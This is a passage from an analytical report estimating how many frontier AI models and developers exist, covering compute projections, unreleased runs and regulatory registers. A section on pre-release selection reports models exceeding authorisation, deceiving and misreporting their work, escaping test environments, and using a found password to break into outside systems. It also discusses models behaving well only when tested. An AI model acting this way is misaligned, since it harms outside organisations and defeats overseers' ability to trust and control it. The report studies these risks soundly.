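The drop of three models between 2024 and 2025 will probably disappear as Epoch AI adds more models, but the drop from 2023 seems partly real.

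Forecasting the number of frontier systems requires an assumption about its growth. Epoch AI's long-run trend for all notable base models is growth of 12% a year. At that rate, the count would have risen from 119 models in 2023 to about 149 in 2025, well above the 95 recorded so far.

### How Epoch AI projects the counts

Epoch AI's May 2025 projection has six inputs. Three of them, multiplied together, give the compute of the largest training run in each future year: spending on its hardware, computing speed per dollar, and the length of the run.

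For example, Grok-3's training compute can be estimated from the cost of its cluster, which Epoch AI puts at about $4 billion. At Epoch AI's mid-range price of $36,000 per H100 chip, including servers and networking, that would buy about 111,000 chips. Each has a peak speed of about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Running them for 100 days at 40% utilisation gives 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 4.6 × 10^26 for the model.

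Epoch AI uses the other three inputs to simulate each year's models, given the largest run. It takes the spread of compute among notable models from 2010 to 2024, expressed as fractions of the largest run, and adjusts it so that a chosen number of models fall within 10% to 100% of the largest run. It then draws as many models from this distribution as it expects developers to release that year, and counts those above each threshold.

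Three inputs vary between scenarios, and the range is wide:

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models near the largest run in 2030 | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Total above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
| Total above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

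In the median column, fixed and relative thresholds again give different counts. Only 11 new models in 2030 are near the largest run, but 235 have passed 10^26 FLOP, because by then that amount of compute is about average for a notable model.

At p = 1%, the chance of at least one bad model would be 46% with 61 models, 91% with 235 and over 99% with 528. At p = 0.1%, the chances would be 6%, 21% and 41%.

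In the first years, the projected count depends mainly on how many developers keep up with the largest run, since nobody else can reach 10^26 FLOP. By 2030, it depends more on the total number of notable models and how compute is distributed among them. The historical distribution is not very stable, so using the one from 2010 instead of 2017 can change the projected count by up to a factor of two.

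Epoch AI checked whether the world could supply enough electricity for all these runs and lowered its investment assumptions as a result. The median scenario still implies about 50 gigawatts for training in 2030, roughly half of what forecasters expect all AI to use. The aggressive scenario implies about 700 gigawatts, which Epoch AI considers plausible but unlikely.

It also tested the method on past data. The projected number of new models in 2024 was off by an average of five across the four highest thresholds when using data up to 2022, and by 8.5 when using data up to 2019. The accuracy is decent, but the errors are not negligible given that only about 20 new models passed 10^25 FLOP in 2024. The test also skipped the investment step and extrapolated the trend in training compute directly, so it gives no evidence about the spending assumptions, which differ most between the scenarios.

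### How Kumar and Manning project them

Kumar and Manning start from the total compute available for AI and work down to individual models. They assume that the total grows about 4.1-fold a year, a weighted average of Dean's 2024 forecast of 3.4-fold growth (three-quarters of the weight) and the 6.3-fold growth in training compute that they measured for 2017 to 2023. They acknowledge that the weights are a judgement call.

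Next they assume that 40% of this compute goes to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to running models, experiments and other uses.

Kumar and Manning then divide the training compute among models of different sizes. In their historical data, each tenfold band of model size used about ten times as much compute in total as the band below it. In 2023, for example, the models in their data used 1.35 × 10^26 FLOP in total. About 90% went to models within a factor of ten of Gemini Ultra, and 8.6% to the next band down. For future years, the simulation fills each band with randomly drawn models until they have used up its compute. They ran it 1,000 times to get a range of outcomes.

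One forecast gives 90% confidence intervals of 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. The median total above 10^25 nearly doubles in 2025 and grows by 41% in 2028, although the number of new models passing the threshold rises each year.

Their result for the relative threshold, a steady median of 14 to 16 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest, follows almost directly from the assumptions. Let s be the share of the year's training compute that the largest run takes. Models within a factor of ten of it take about 90% of the total. If their sizes spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, they average about 39% of the largest run. The number of such models is then roughly

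0.9 ÷ (0.39 × s)

Total compute cancels out, so the number of models near the frontier stays the same however fast compute grows, unless s changes. Kumar and Manning draw s from a range centred on about 16%, which gives between 14 and 15 models. A share of 5% would give 46 models, and a share of 50% would give fewer than five.

So the steady count assumes that the largest run's share of compute will stay stable. That share was 46% in 2020, when GPT-3 came out, and about 10% in 2024. With so few years of data, it is hard to predict. The 90% interval for 2028, from seven to 35 models, is a better guide to what the method can support than the stable median.

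Kumar and Manning tested their model against observed counts from 2020 to 2023, and all 24 fell inside its 90% intervals. This supports the model less than an independent test would, because they had chosen the ranges for their inputs using data from 2017 to 2023, which include the test years. Some of the intervals are also very wide. The one for AI models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP by the end of 2023 ran from 36 to 128, and the observed count was 54.

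### The projections so far

For 10^26 FLOP the two projections start close together and then separate:

| Date | Epoch AI, median | Kumar and Manning, median and 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | about 10 | 7 (3 to 11) |
| End of 2026 | about 30 | 24 (12 to 38) |
| End of 2027 | about 80 | 47 (27 to 81) |
| End of 2028 | – | 81 (45 to 148) |
| End of 2029 | over 200 | – |

Their early agreement is only mild reassurance, since both use Epoch AI's database of notable models.

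The number of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has roughly matched the forecast. Kumar and Manning expected 45 by the end of 2025, with an interval of 32 to 64. The count had reached 33 by the middle of that year, including about nine models added in the first half. Another nine in the second half would have brought it to 42.

The known count above 10^26 FLOP is three, which is at the bottom of Kumar and Manning's interval for the end of 2025 and well below Epoch AI's median. Three is a minimum, because Epoch AI has not published a full tally since mid-2025 and developers rarely disclose compute. But there are signs that undercounting does not explain the whole gap.

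One is the size of the largest known run. In Epoch AI's median scenario, training compute grows 4.6-fold a year from Grok-3, which would put the largest run at about 5 × 10^27 FLOP by September 2026. The largest run Epoch AI knew of then was still Grok 4, at a tenth of that. Larger runs may well exist. A commenter on the 2026 LessWrong post *My picture of the present in AI* estimated about 10^27 FLOP for Anthropic's Claude Mythos and for an OpenAI model known as Spud, assuming the equivalent of about 200,000 H100 chips running for three months at 40% utilisation. Even if that estimate is right, the largest runs are about a fifth of the size the trend implied.

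*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since said most of its frontier models used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including post-training, and many used considerably less. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov notes that the statement covers most of the Claude models released in 2026, so the largest ones, such as Mythos and Fable, could still exceed 10^26. Anthropic's statement also casts some doubt on the estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 for the older Claude Opus 4. Without that model, the known total would be two, both from xAI.

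Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives two reasons for the pause in very large runs. Developers ran short of chips and had to wait for new data centres, and they found more efficient ways than pre-training to turn compute into performance. Epoch AI's researchers expected both to be temporary and thought that GPT-6 would need more pre-training compute than GPT-4.5. If they are right, the projected models may arrive late, but the long-run totals could still be roughly accurate.

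The medians of 24 and 30 for the end of 2026 look too high, though. Reaching them would take more than 20 new models above 10^26 FLOP since mid-2025, and one leading developer kept most of its releases in that period below that level. Epoch AI's conservative scenario of about ten models seems closer, but this is a guess without a current tally.

Given Anthropic's statement, a count above 10^26 FLOP would leave out some Claude models that, according to Nesov, pushed the frontier of capabilities. A relative threshold might not include them either. If Mythos took 10^27 FLOP, a threshold of a tenth of that would be 10^26, and the same models would fall at or below it.

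## Training runs that public lists miss

Public lists such as Epoch AI's leave out models that developers train but never announce. There could be many of these, because developers use most of their research computing for work that doesn't directly produce a named model. That work yields some capable systems, but part of it yields only measurements.

### Where the rest of the computing goes

Epoch AI estimated that roughly 10% of OpenAI's spending on research and development computing in 2024 went to final training runs, the ones that produce the versions a developer releases. According to figures OpenAI gave investors, it spent $3 billion on training compute that year and recorded another $1 billion for research compute, a cost it was spreading over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the research cost $2 billion and the total $5 billion. The final runs of the models released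 from April 2024 to March 2025 cost about $500 million. The share is approximate because the investor figures date from September 2024 and include a projection for the last quarter.

Denain and Wu repeated the exercise for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that disclosed their R&D computing costs when they went public in January 2026.

| Developer | Period | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs |
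|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

A company behind the frontier should need fewer experiments, since it can copy what already works. Final runs would then take a higher share of its spending, which fits MiniMax but not Z.ai. MiniMax's share depends heavily on a rough estimate for one video model, Hailuo 02. Without the Hailuo models, the share would be about 12%, though that is a lower bound because the total still includes R&D spending on Hailuo. Experiments also use chips less efficiently than final runs, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations performed than of spending.

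Anthropic's figures are more recent but less detailed. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, and estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went to training, research and internal use. The filing does not separate final training runs from experiments.

Much of the remaining R&D computing goes to small experiments. Before committing to a large run, developers test ideas on smaller models and check whether the gains hold as size increases. They also generate synthetic data. Most of the experimental models are probably far too weak to matter for catastrophic risk.

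Large runs can also fail. Developers save a model's weights at intervals, so after a hardware fault or a bad stretch of training they can continue the same run from a saved version. If they abandon that run and start again from random weights, they have begun a second one. Little is publicly known about how often developers restart large runs this way.

After pre-training, a developer may post-train one base model in several ways and release only the version it likes best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) gives a rare count of such candidates, based on data from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where people compare answers from anonymous models. The paper found that Meta tested 27 private models there in March 2025, just before it released two Llama 4 models, and that Google had 10 in the period studied. Meta's total rises to 43 if Arena's separate vision leaderboard is included. Most of these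 models were probably variants of a few base models, so the counts are a poor guide to the number of training runs.

### An upper limit on hidden runs

A developer's total computing limits how many large runs it could be hiding. Let C be the compute it has for training in a year and r the compute of one run. If it completes n runs of at least that size, they use at least n × r in total, which cannot exceed C. Therefore

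n ≤ C ÷ r

The same calculation works in dollars. For OpenAI in 2024, C is at most the $5 billion it spent on R&D computing, and r is the cost of training GPT-4.5, its largest model of the period. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The geometric means of these ranges are about 63,000 chips, 122 days and $2.12, which gives a cost of about $390 million. OpenAI could therefore have paid for at most 12 runs of that size. The limit is 38 runs if all three inputs are at the low end of their ranges and four if all three are at the high end.

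The limit is much looser for smaller runs. At the same price and 40% utilisation, a run of 10^25 FLOP would have cost about $15 million, so OpenAI's budget could have covered more than 300 of them. By the end of 2024, public lists included 24 models above that level from all developers combined.

The true numbers must be well below these limits. The $5 billion also paid for small experiments, synthetic data and chips that sat idle while researchers fixed failed jobs. Runs of different sizes share one budget, so OpenAI couldn't have done both 12 of the largest and 300 of the smaller ones. A large run also needs many connected chips at once. If a run the size of GPT-4.5 occupies its cluster for 90 to 165 days, that cluster can complete only two to four a year.

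Any large model that OpenAI trained and never released falls in the 90% that did not go to final runs. Counting only the other 10% would lower the limit to one run the size of GPT-4.5, namely GPT-4.5 itself, but would not rule out hidden runs. Denain and Wu offer better, though indirect, evidence. They think that OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai probably either released their largest models in 2025 or built their non-public commercial models with a little extra training on the same bases. If so, few of the very largest runs were missing from public view that year.

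The limit has since risen. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had computing capacity equivalent to about 1.7 million H100 chips at the end of 2025. At 40% utilisation, these could perform 2.1 × 10^28 FLOP in a year. If OpenAI uses two-thirds of this for R&D, roughly the share Anthropic used in early 2026, C is 1.4 × 10^28 FLOP. That is enough for 28 runs the size of Grok 4, or about 1,400 runs of 10^25 FLOP.

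However, a growing share of R&D computing probably goes to running finished models. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* notes that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, has recently doubled about every month. This makes C/r a worse guide to the number of training runs than it was in 2024.

### Large models held back

Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth is the best-documented large model that its developer trained and did not release. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) reports that it has 288 billion active parameters and a training mixture of more than 30 trillion tokens. If Meta trained it on about 30 trillion tokens, the usual formula gives a training compute of 6 × (2.88 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) ≈ 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP, more than was used for Llama 3.1 405B.

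Nusca (2025) writes in *Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* that Meta reportedly postponed Behemoth's release to June 2025, and then to the autumn or later, because its engineers were struggling to improve the model significantly. BusinessGhana's *Meta built its AI reputation on openness* cites a New York Times report that Meta finished training the model but stopped testing it when the company set up a new AI laboratory. According to *Life After Llama*, the first model Meta released after that reorganisation was Muse Spark, whose weights are private.

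Behemoth appears on Epoch AI's list only because Meta announced it early. Meta may have trained other models that it never announced. "We haven't released everything we've developed historically," a spokesperson said.

OpenAI, by contrast, dropped GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. It had planned to release the model in October 2026 but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the model fell short in staying within its authorisation and in reporting its work to users. In internal tests, it was also more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done.

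OpenAI rejected one post-trained version, GPT-6.1 Astra, but kept the base model. It plans to build later GPT-6 models from that base, according to 24 Chasa's *OpenAI отмени пускането на новия си модел GPT-6.1 Astra*, a Bulgarian summary of the Wall Street Journal's report. Leaving out GPT-6.1 Astra would make a count of post-trained systems one too low, but it wouldn't change a count of training runs as long as the list includes a later model from the same base.

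Other cases are less clear. The Decoder notes that Anthropic never released Claude 3.5 Opus, a larger model in its 2024 series. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its work on an earlier Astra model in August 2026 over cybersecurity concerns. The following month, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to businesses first, so a public list would still have included that model, but later. Anthropic also postponed the pre-training of a new base model by more than a month to better protect its weights from theft. That delay does not add a hidden run to the count, because the run had not started.

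### What selection before release does to the risk

Developers test models before release and hold some back, which should make the released ones safer than the full set of models they trained. Suppose each candidate has probability p of a flaw and the tests catch a flawed candidate with probability d. If every sound candidate passes, the chance that a released model has the flaw is

p(1 − d) ÷ (1 − pd)

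With p = 1% and d = 80%, the chance falls to about 0.2%. For a flaw that the tests can't detect, d is zero and the chance stays at 1%. OpenAI's tests caught GPT-6.1 Astra exceeding its authorisation, but this is little evidence of whether they would catch, say, a goal that the model pursues only after release.

Models that recognise tests make this worse. Business Today's *‘Resist shutdown, conceal info’* quotes Anthropic's share prospectus, which calls models' possible awareness of evaluations a significant limitation on assessing their safety. Screening does not always lower p, because selection can favour a flawed model that behaves especially well when tested. For example, if sound candidates hypothetically passed half the time and flawed ones 90% of the time, the chance that a released model is flawed would rise from 1% to 1.8%.

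Screening also doesn't prevent harm that occurs before the decision to release. A developer might give five candidates access to real tools and release only one. If each has a 1% chance of the flaw (p = 1%) and the candidates are independent, the chance that at least one of the five has it is 4.9%, even if the released model's chance is only 0.2%. Candidates from the same base model are not fully independent, so the real figure would be lower than 4.9%.

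Models have already done damage during testing. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* describes four models that reached external computer systems because of a setup error in a cybersecurity test, in sessions of 10 to 34 hours. One of them, an early version of a model, found a stored password and used it to gain administrator access to another organisation's system. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* recounts how two OpenAI models got out of their test environments and broke into Hugging Face. A developer can therefore reject a model after it has caused the harm that the count is meant to capture.

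### Which hidden models are draws

Whether an unreleased model is a draw depends on who could use it and what it could do:

| Hidden model | For accidental flaws that could do harm inside the developer | For misuse by the public |
|---|---|---|
| Small experiment | No, if it is too weak to do the harm | No |
| Abandoned large run | Only if staff used a saved version | No |
| Early version of a continuing run | Yes, if staff gave it tools or real work | No |
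| Rejected post-trained candidate | Yes, for post-training flaws, if staff used it | Only if outsiders had access |
| Finished model kept internal | Yes, if staff used it | No, unless someone steals the weights |

A developer's unlisted training runs don't count as additional independent systems when the concern is a flaw in that developer's choices, because the same organisation made all of them. Meta's private candidates on Chatbot Arena were only partly secret, since members of the public could send them requests without knowing which models they were using.

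Meta trained Maverick, one of its released Llama 4 models, partly to match the outputs of the unreleased Behemoth. A flaw in Behemoth might therefore have affected Maverick, in which case the two models would not be independent.

Denain and Wu say that the main obstacle to extending their analysis is a lack of reliable data on compute spending. More companies may disclose such figures as they go public, but spending alone isn't enough to count the training runs that public lists miss, because a budget of $1 billion could pay for two very large runs or thousands of experiments. Anthropic's filing describes its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not explain how the company divides it between training, research and serving customers.

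To settle the number, each developer would have to list every training run above a set compute level, including abandoned ones, with its compute and the base model it started from. Developers would also have to disclose which versions staff used internally, what tools those versions had, and how many candidates they rejected and after which tests. They could do this without publishing their training methods. Outsiders would need a way to check the list. Anthropic plans to host embedded evaluators, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, and they could check it if they are allowed to see the records of training runs.

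## How many organisations train frontier models

By mid-2025, twelve organisations had trained at least one of the 33 models that Epoch AI lists at or above 10^25 FLOP. The list does not name the developers, but the model names are enough to sort it:

| Developer | Models on the list |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 |
| Google | 6 |
| Anthropic | 5 |
| Inflection, Meta, Mistral, xAI, Zhipu (now Z.ai) | 2 each |
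| Aramco, ByteDance, Huawei, NVIDIA | 1 each |

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together account for 19 of the 33 models, or 58%.

The number of developers is less uncertain than the number of models. All eight entries without a compute estimate belong to OpenAI or Google, which both have other models well above the threshold. Seven of the twelve developers have at least one model with an estimate above 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, high enough to stay above the threshold after allowing for a typical error in the benchmark method. The other five are on the list only because of models close to the threshold. Three of these (Inflection, NVIDIA and Huawei) have high-precision estimates. The estimates for Mistral, a French company, and Aramco, the Saudi oil company, are less precise, so there may be only ten developers. There could also be more than twelve, since Epoch AI can't rule out 22 further models. One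 of them is the video generator Kling, whose Chinese developer, Kuaishou, would be the thirteenth.

### The effective number of developers

A plain count gives Aramco, with one model, the same weight as OpenAI, with eight. The effective number of developers takes the uneven sizes into account. If s₁, s₂ and so on are the developers' shares of all the models, then

effective number = 1 ÷ (s₁² + s₂² + … )

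If k developers have equal shares, the effective number is k, because each share is 1/k and the squares add up to 1/k, whose reciprocal is k. If one developer has nearly everything, the effective number is close to one. Economists use the same sum of squared shares, called the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, to measure market concentration.

In Epoch AI's list, the squares of the model counts are 64, 36 and 25 for the three largest developers, 4 for each of the next five, and 1 for each of the last four. They add up to 149, and the list has 33 models, so the effective number of developers is 33² ÷ 149 ≈ 7.3. If you pick an entry at random twice, the chance that both come from the same developer is about 14%, the same as with 7.3 developers of equal size.

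If every developer is equally likely to have a flaw in its choices, the formula for at least one bad system needs the number of developers, 12, rather than the effective number, 7.3. A company with one model can write bad safety guidelines as easily as a company with eight. If each developer has a 1% chance of the flaw, the chance that at least one of the 12 has it is 11%, and using 7.3 would understate it as 7%. The effective number is more useful for judging how far a flaw would spread. A flaw at OpenAI could affect eight models on the list, while a flaw at Aramco could affect only one.

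The result also depends on which models go into it:

| Models included | Models | Developers | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole list | 33 | 12 | 7.3 |
| Whole list, with GPT-4o, o1 and o3 as one training run | 31 | 12 | 7.9 |
| Estimated to be within a factor of ten of Grok-3 | 6 | 5 | 4.5 |
| The same six plus the eight without an estimate | 14 | 5 | 3.5 |

If models that may be near the frontier but whose compute is uncertain are included, the number of models more than doubles, but the number of developers stays at five: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. The effective number of developers falls, because all the extra models come from two companies.

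### Why another tally looks different

Stanford HAI's tally of notable models released in 2025 gives a different ranking. OpenAI leads with 19, followed by Google with 12, Alibaba with 11, Anthropic with 7 and xAI with 5. The other 15 organisations, including DeepSeek, LG AI Research, Moonshot and several universities, have one to four models each. The chart has 90 entries in total, and the effective number of organisations is about 10.

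Most of the difference comes from the selection rule. A model can be notable without being large, so Alibaba ranks third even though none of its models is among the 33. Its Qwen2.5-72B, for example, is slightly below the threshold.

The two sources also cover different periods. Epoch AI's list is cumulative and goes back to GPT-4, while Stanford HAI's ranking covers a single year and doesn't include Inflection, Mistral, Huawei or Aramco. The order changes again over a longer period. From 2014 to 2025, Google had 191 notable models, Meta 86 and OpenAI 59, but a good part of Google's lead comes from years when OpenAI was new or didn't yet exist.

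Stanford HAI's tally also seems to count some models more than once. Universities and their institutes have nine of its 90 entries, although only six of the year's models involved academia (one purely academic model and five collaborations with industry). Crediting every partner is reasonable in a ranking of research output, but it inflates a count of independent systems.

### Entry and exit since 2020

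Google and OpenAI released the only known models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP in 2020. By the end of March 2024, Rahman and colleagues had confirmed 81 models above that level, from 18 countries. US organisations had developed 43 of them and Chinese organisations 19. The Chinese developers included large companies such as Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei, and start-ups such as DeepSeek and Baichuan. Companies working alone had produced 71 of the 81, and universities working alone only two.

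The number of developers also grew at the 10^25 FLOP threshold, but this growth came later and then nearly stopped. Sorting Epoch AI's list by release date gives three developers by the end of 2023 (OpenAI, Inflection and Google). Eight more joined in 2024 (Anthropic, Meta, Mistral, xAI, NVIDIA, Zhipu, ByteDance and Aramco). Huawei was the only newcomer in the first half of 2025, although the established developers kept adding models.

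Cost is one likely reason so few organisations train frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. These figures include the cost of serving customers, so they overstate what a new developer would need to spend. Still, a start-up now needs far more money to catch up with the leaders than it did in 2023.

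Mergers can reduce the number of developers even when no one stops training models. Until April 2023, Google had two large AI research groups, Google Brain in the United States and DeepMind in the United Kingdom. Rahman and colleagues list them as separate developers before that date, and DeepMind developed every large model made solely in the UK. Google then combined them into Google DeepMind. Stanford HAI lists DeepMind's models under Google throughout, so the two sources disagree about how many organisations there were in 2021, for example. DeepMind had belonged to Google or its parent company since 2014, but it had its own leadership and chose its own projects. For flaws that come from such choices, it is probably better to count the two groups separately in the years before the merger.

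The American start-up Inflection announced Inflection-2.5 in March 2024, and within two weeks Microsoft had hired two of Inflection's three founders and most of its staff. The UK's competition regulator examined the deal as a merger and cleared it. Inflection still exists, but it turned to AI services for businesses and stopped competing to build the largest models. Microsoft has no model among the 33.

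Epoch AI's twelve developers therefore include Inflection, which had stopped competing more than a year earlier. Without Inflection, there are 11 developers and 31 models, and the effective number falls to 6.6. These figures are better for estimating how many organisations might produce a dangerous model next year. Inflection's two models still count when assessing dangers from models that already exist.

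### The roster in late 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had the strongest publicly available models in late 2026. Two other US developers, Meta and xAI, also have the means to train at the largest scale, making five in total, and xAI has the largest known training run. These are the same five that had models within a factor of ten of Grok-3's training scale in mid-2025.

The next group is mostly Chinese and is harder to count. Epoch AI's revenue analysis covers what it calls China's six leading AI firms. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), by AIAL, an AI accountability group in Dublin, mentions eight Chinese developers with current models: MiniMax, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Xiaomi and Huawei. Adding Z.ai and ByteDance would make ten.

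How far behind they are depends on the measure. Epoch AI finds that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its index of cyber capabilities, scores as well as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. But AIAL cites news reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 is comparable to the larger US models. Epoch AI's figure is better evidence because it comes from a consistent set of tests, but it covers only cyber capabilities, and the gap may differ for other abilities.

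A developer six or seven months behind the leader can still meet a relative threshold, such as training compute within a factor of ten of the largest run. If the compute of the largest runs grows fivefold a year, the leader uses 5^(6.5/12) ≈ 2.4 times as much as a developer 6.5 months behind. This assumes the lag comes from compute alone. A developer with more efficient methods, or one that learns from the leaders' models, could be six months behind in ability while using a small fraction of the leaders' compute.

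So the late-2026 count could be three, five or about 15, depending on how far behind the frontier a developer can be and still be counted. If each developer has an independent 1% chance of some developer-level flaw, the chance that at least one has such a flaw is 3%, 5% or 14%. As with compute thresholds, the widest count suits dangers that start at a fixed level of capability, and the narrower counts suit dangers that only the most capable current models pose.

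### What makes a developer separate

Each of these counts treats a company as one independent unit, but companies share owners, suppliers, people and sometimes weights. These links matter to the extent that they could give two developers the same flaw, which depends on who makes the decision that would cause that flaw.

#### Owners

Google competes with Anthropic and also owns part of it. The stake was 14%, according to court filings in early 2025, with no voting rights or board seats. Google can therefore profit from Anthropic's success but can't order it to skip a safety test, so it makes sense to count them as two developers. The case would be different if one company controlled the release dates and safety budgets of two laboratories, because a reckless decision by its leaders would affect both.

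Outsiders often can't see who owns private AI companies. New York's new law on frontier developers will help a little. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, a private company must tell the state about everyone who owns 5% or more of it or did in the past five years. A publicly traded company has to name only owners of 50% or more. Anthropic has filed for a share listing, and once its shares trade publicly, it would no longer have to disclose a stake like Google's. The law doesn't clearly require the state to publish the ownership details.

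#### Clouds and chips

Anthropic also rents computing from Google, including the TPU chips that Google designs and uses for its own models. Nearly all developers depend on the same chip manufacturer. Stanford HAI reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, and that NVIDIA designs account for more than 60% of the world's AI computing capacity.

Sharing a chip seems unlikely to give two models the same unwanted goal, because the developers still choose their own data, training methods and tests. Shared hardware matters more for the timing of training runs and for theft. An interruption at TSMC would delay many developers at once, and if two developers keep their weights with the same cloud provider, one security failure there could expose both sets. When assessing the risk of theft, it might be better to count cloud providers than developers.

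#### People

Former OpenAI employees, several of whom had worked on GPT-3, founded Anthropic in 2021. They brought experience with OpenAI's methods and presumably some of its blind spots. The two companies have since trained their own models and written their own safety policies, and their approaches have had five years to diverge. Researchers keep moving between laboratories, which spreads both good safety practices and mistakes.

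This link probably makes developers' flaws more alike than the plain count implies, but nobody has measured by how much. The Inflection case is at the other extreme. When most of a team moves to one new employer, the organisation that made the decisions has in effect moved too, whether or not the old company keeps its name.

#### Weights

A company that starts from another developer's weights, as Deep Cogito did when it fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3, has the weakest claim to be counted separately, at least when the concern is flaws in the base model. But such a company does its own post-training and testing, so it can add flaws or remove them.

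The EU's one-third rule for modified models also determines when such a company becomes a provider in its own right. If the company doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the European Commission uses a fixed threshold instead. This is a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model counts as posing systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) otherwise.

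Under the fallback, two companies could do exactly the same work and be classified differently because one knew more about the original model. Thomson Reuters' final training run on Alibaba's Qwen3.5 took at most about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. If Alibaba had used 3 × 10^24 FLOP for the original and Thomson Reuters knew this, the limit would be 10^24 FLOP, and Thomson Reuters would not be a provider. If it didn't know, the limit would be 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, and even a tenth of the maximum estimate for its run would make it a provider.

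The law also counts a company as the provider if it commissions a model and sells it under its own name, even if a contractor did all the technical work. This definition suits a count of organisations that make safety decisions, though a contractor could still make the same mistakes in models it trains for several clients.

Developers also train on some of the same data and on one another's outputs, both of which can make their models alike even when the companies have no other connection.

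### Legal registers

Governments have begun to require frontier developers to identify themselves, which could eventually replace some of the guesswork. The main rules differ in whom they cover and what they make public:

| Law | Who must comply | Official list of developers or models |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of models above 10^25 FLOP, or of models the Commission designates | The Act requires a list of models; none appears to be public |
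| New York RAISE Act | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP with more than $500 million in annual revenue | The state must publish one under a rule that starts in January 2027 |
| California SB 53 | The same group, for its main duties | No register |

#### The European Union

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the EU's condition, or of knowing that it will. A model usually meets the condition by passing 10^25 FLOP of training compute. The Commission may therefore learn of some models while they are still in training, long before Epoch AI could find them.

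The same article requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets (reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 52.6*). But the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), which announces the start of enforcement that August, names no such models. The Commission also has not said how many notifications it has received.

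Even a complete EU list would differ from a list based on compute alone. Providers can argue that a model above the threshold is less capable than its compute suggests, and if the Commission agrees, the model is left off the list. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold if it is capable or influential enough. It treats all versions that one provider develops from the same large pre-training run as a single model, whatever names the provider sells them under, because nobody yet knows how to tell which later changes are big enough to make a model new.

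An official list published in 2026 could also be accurate and still omit almost all the models that researchers have counted, because models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 don't have to comply until August 2027. Epoch AI's list of 33 models stops at about May 2025, so nearly all of them qualify for this delay if their developers offered them in Europe. A newer release can also qualify if it comes from the same pre-training run as a version that was on the EU market before the cutoff.

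The signatories of the EU's voluntary code of practice offer a rough substitute. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, plus xAI, which has signed only the safety chapter. Many of them, such as the Italian telecoms company Fastweb, are far from the frontier. The signatories include only five of the twelve developers on Epoch AI's list: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Mistral and xAI. Meta and all the Chinese developers are missing.

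The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* states that most providers of the most advanced models have signed the code. If the five signatories above are the only signatories with such models, the Commission is counting at most nine providers, because five must be a majority. If Amazon and Microsoft, which have also signed, have such models too, the maximum is 13. These limits are inferred loosely from the word "most" and cover only the European market, but they fit the range of 5 to 15 companies worldwide in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*.

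Far more companies train general-purpose models below the frontier. The EU's indicative threshold for a general-purpose model is 10^23 FLOP of training compute. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that on 29 August 2026 the Commission demanded information from more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summary of their training data nor joined its informal talks. The Commission also sent separate safety questions to developers of some of the most advanced models, but did not name those developers.

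The published summaries are a poor basis for counting models. AIAL had found 39 by early August and thought another 20 were missing. Google covers whole families of models with one document, while Anthropic and Mistral publish separate ones for models in the same family. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, and AIAL couldn't tell whether this was because Sol derives from Luna. AIAL found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax.

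#### New York and other US states

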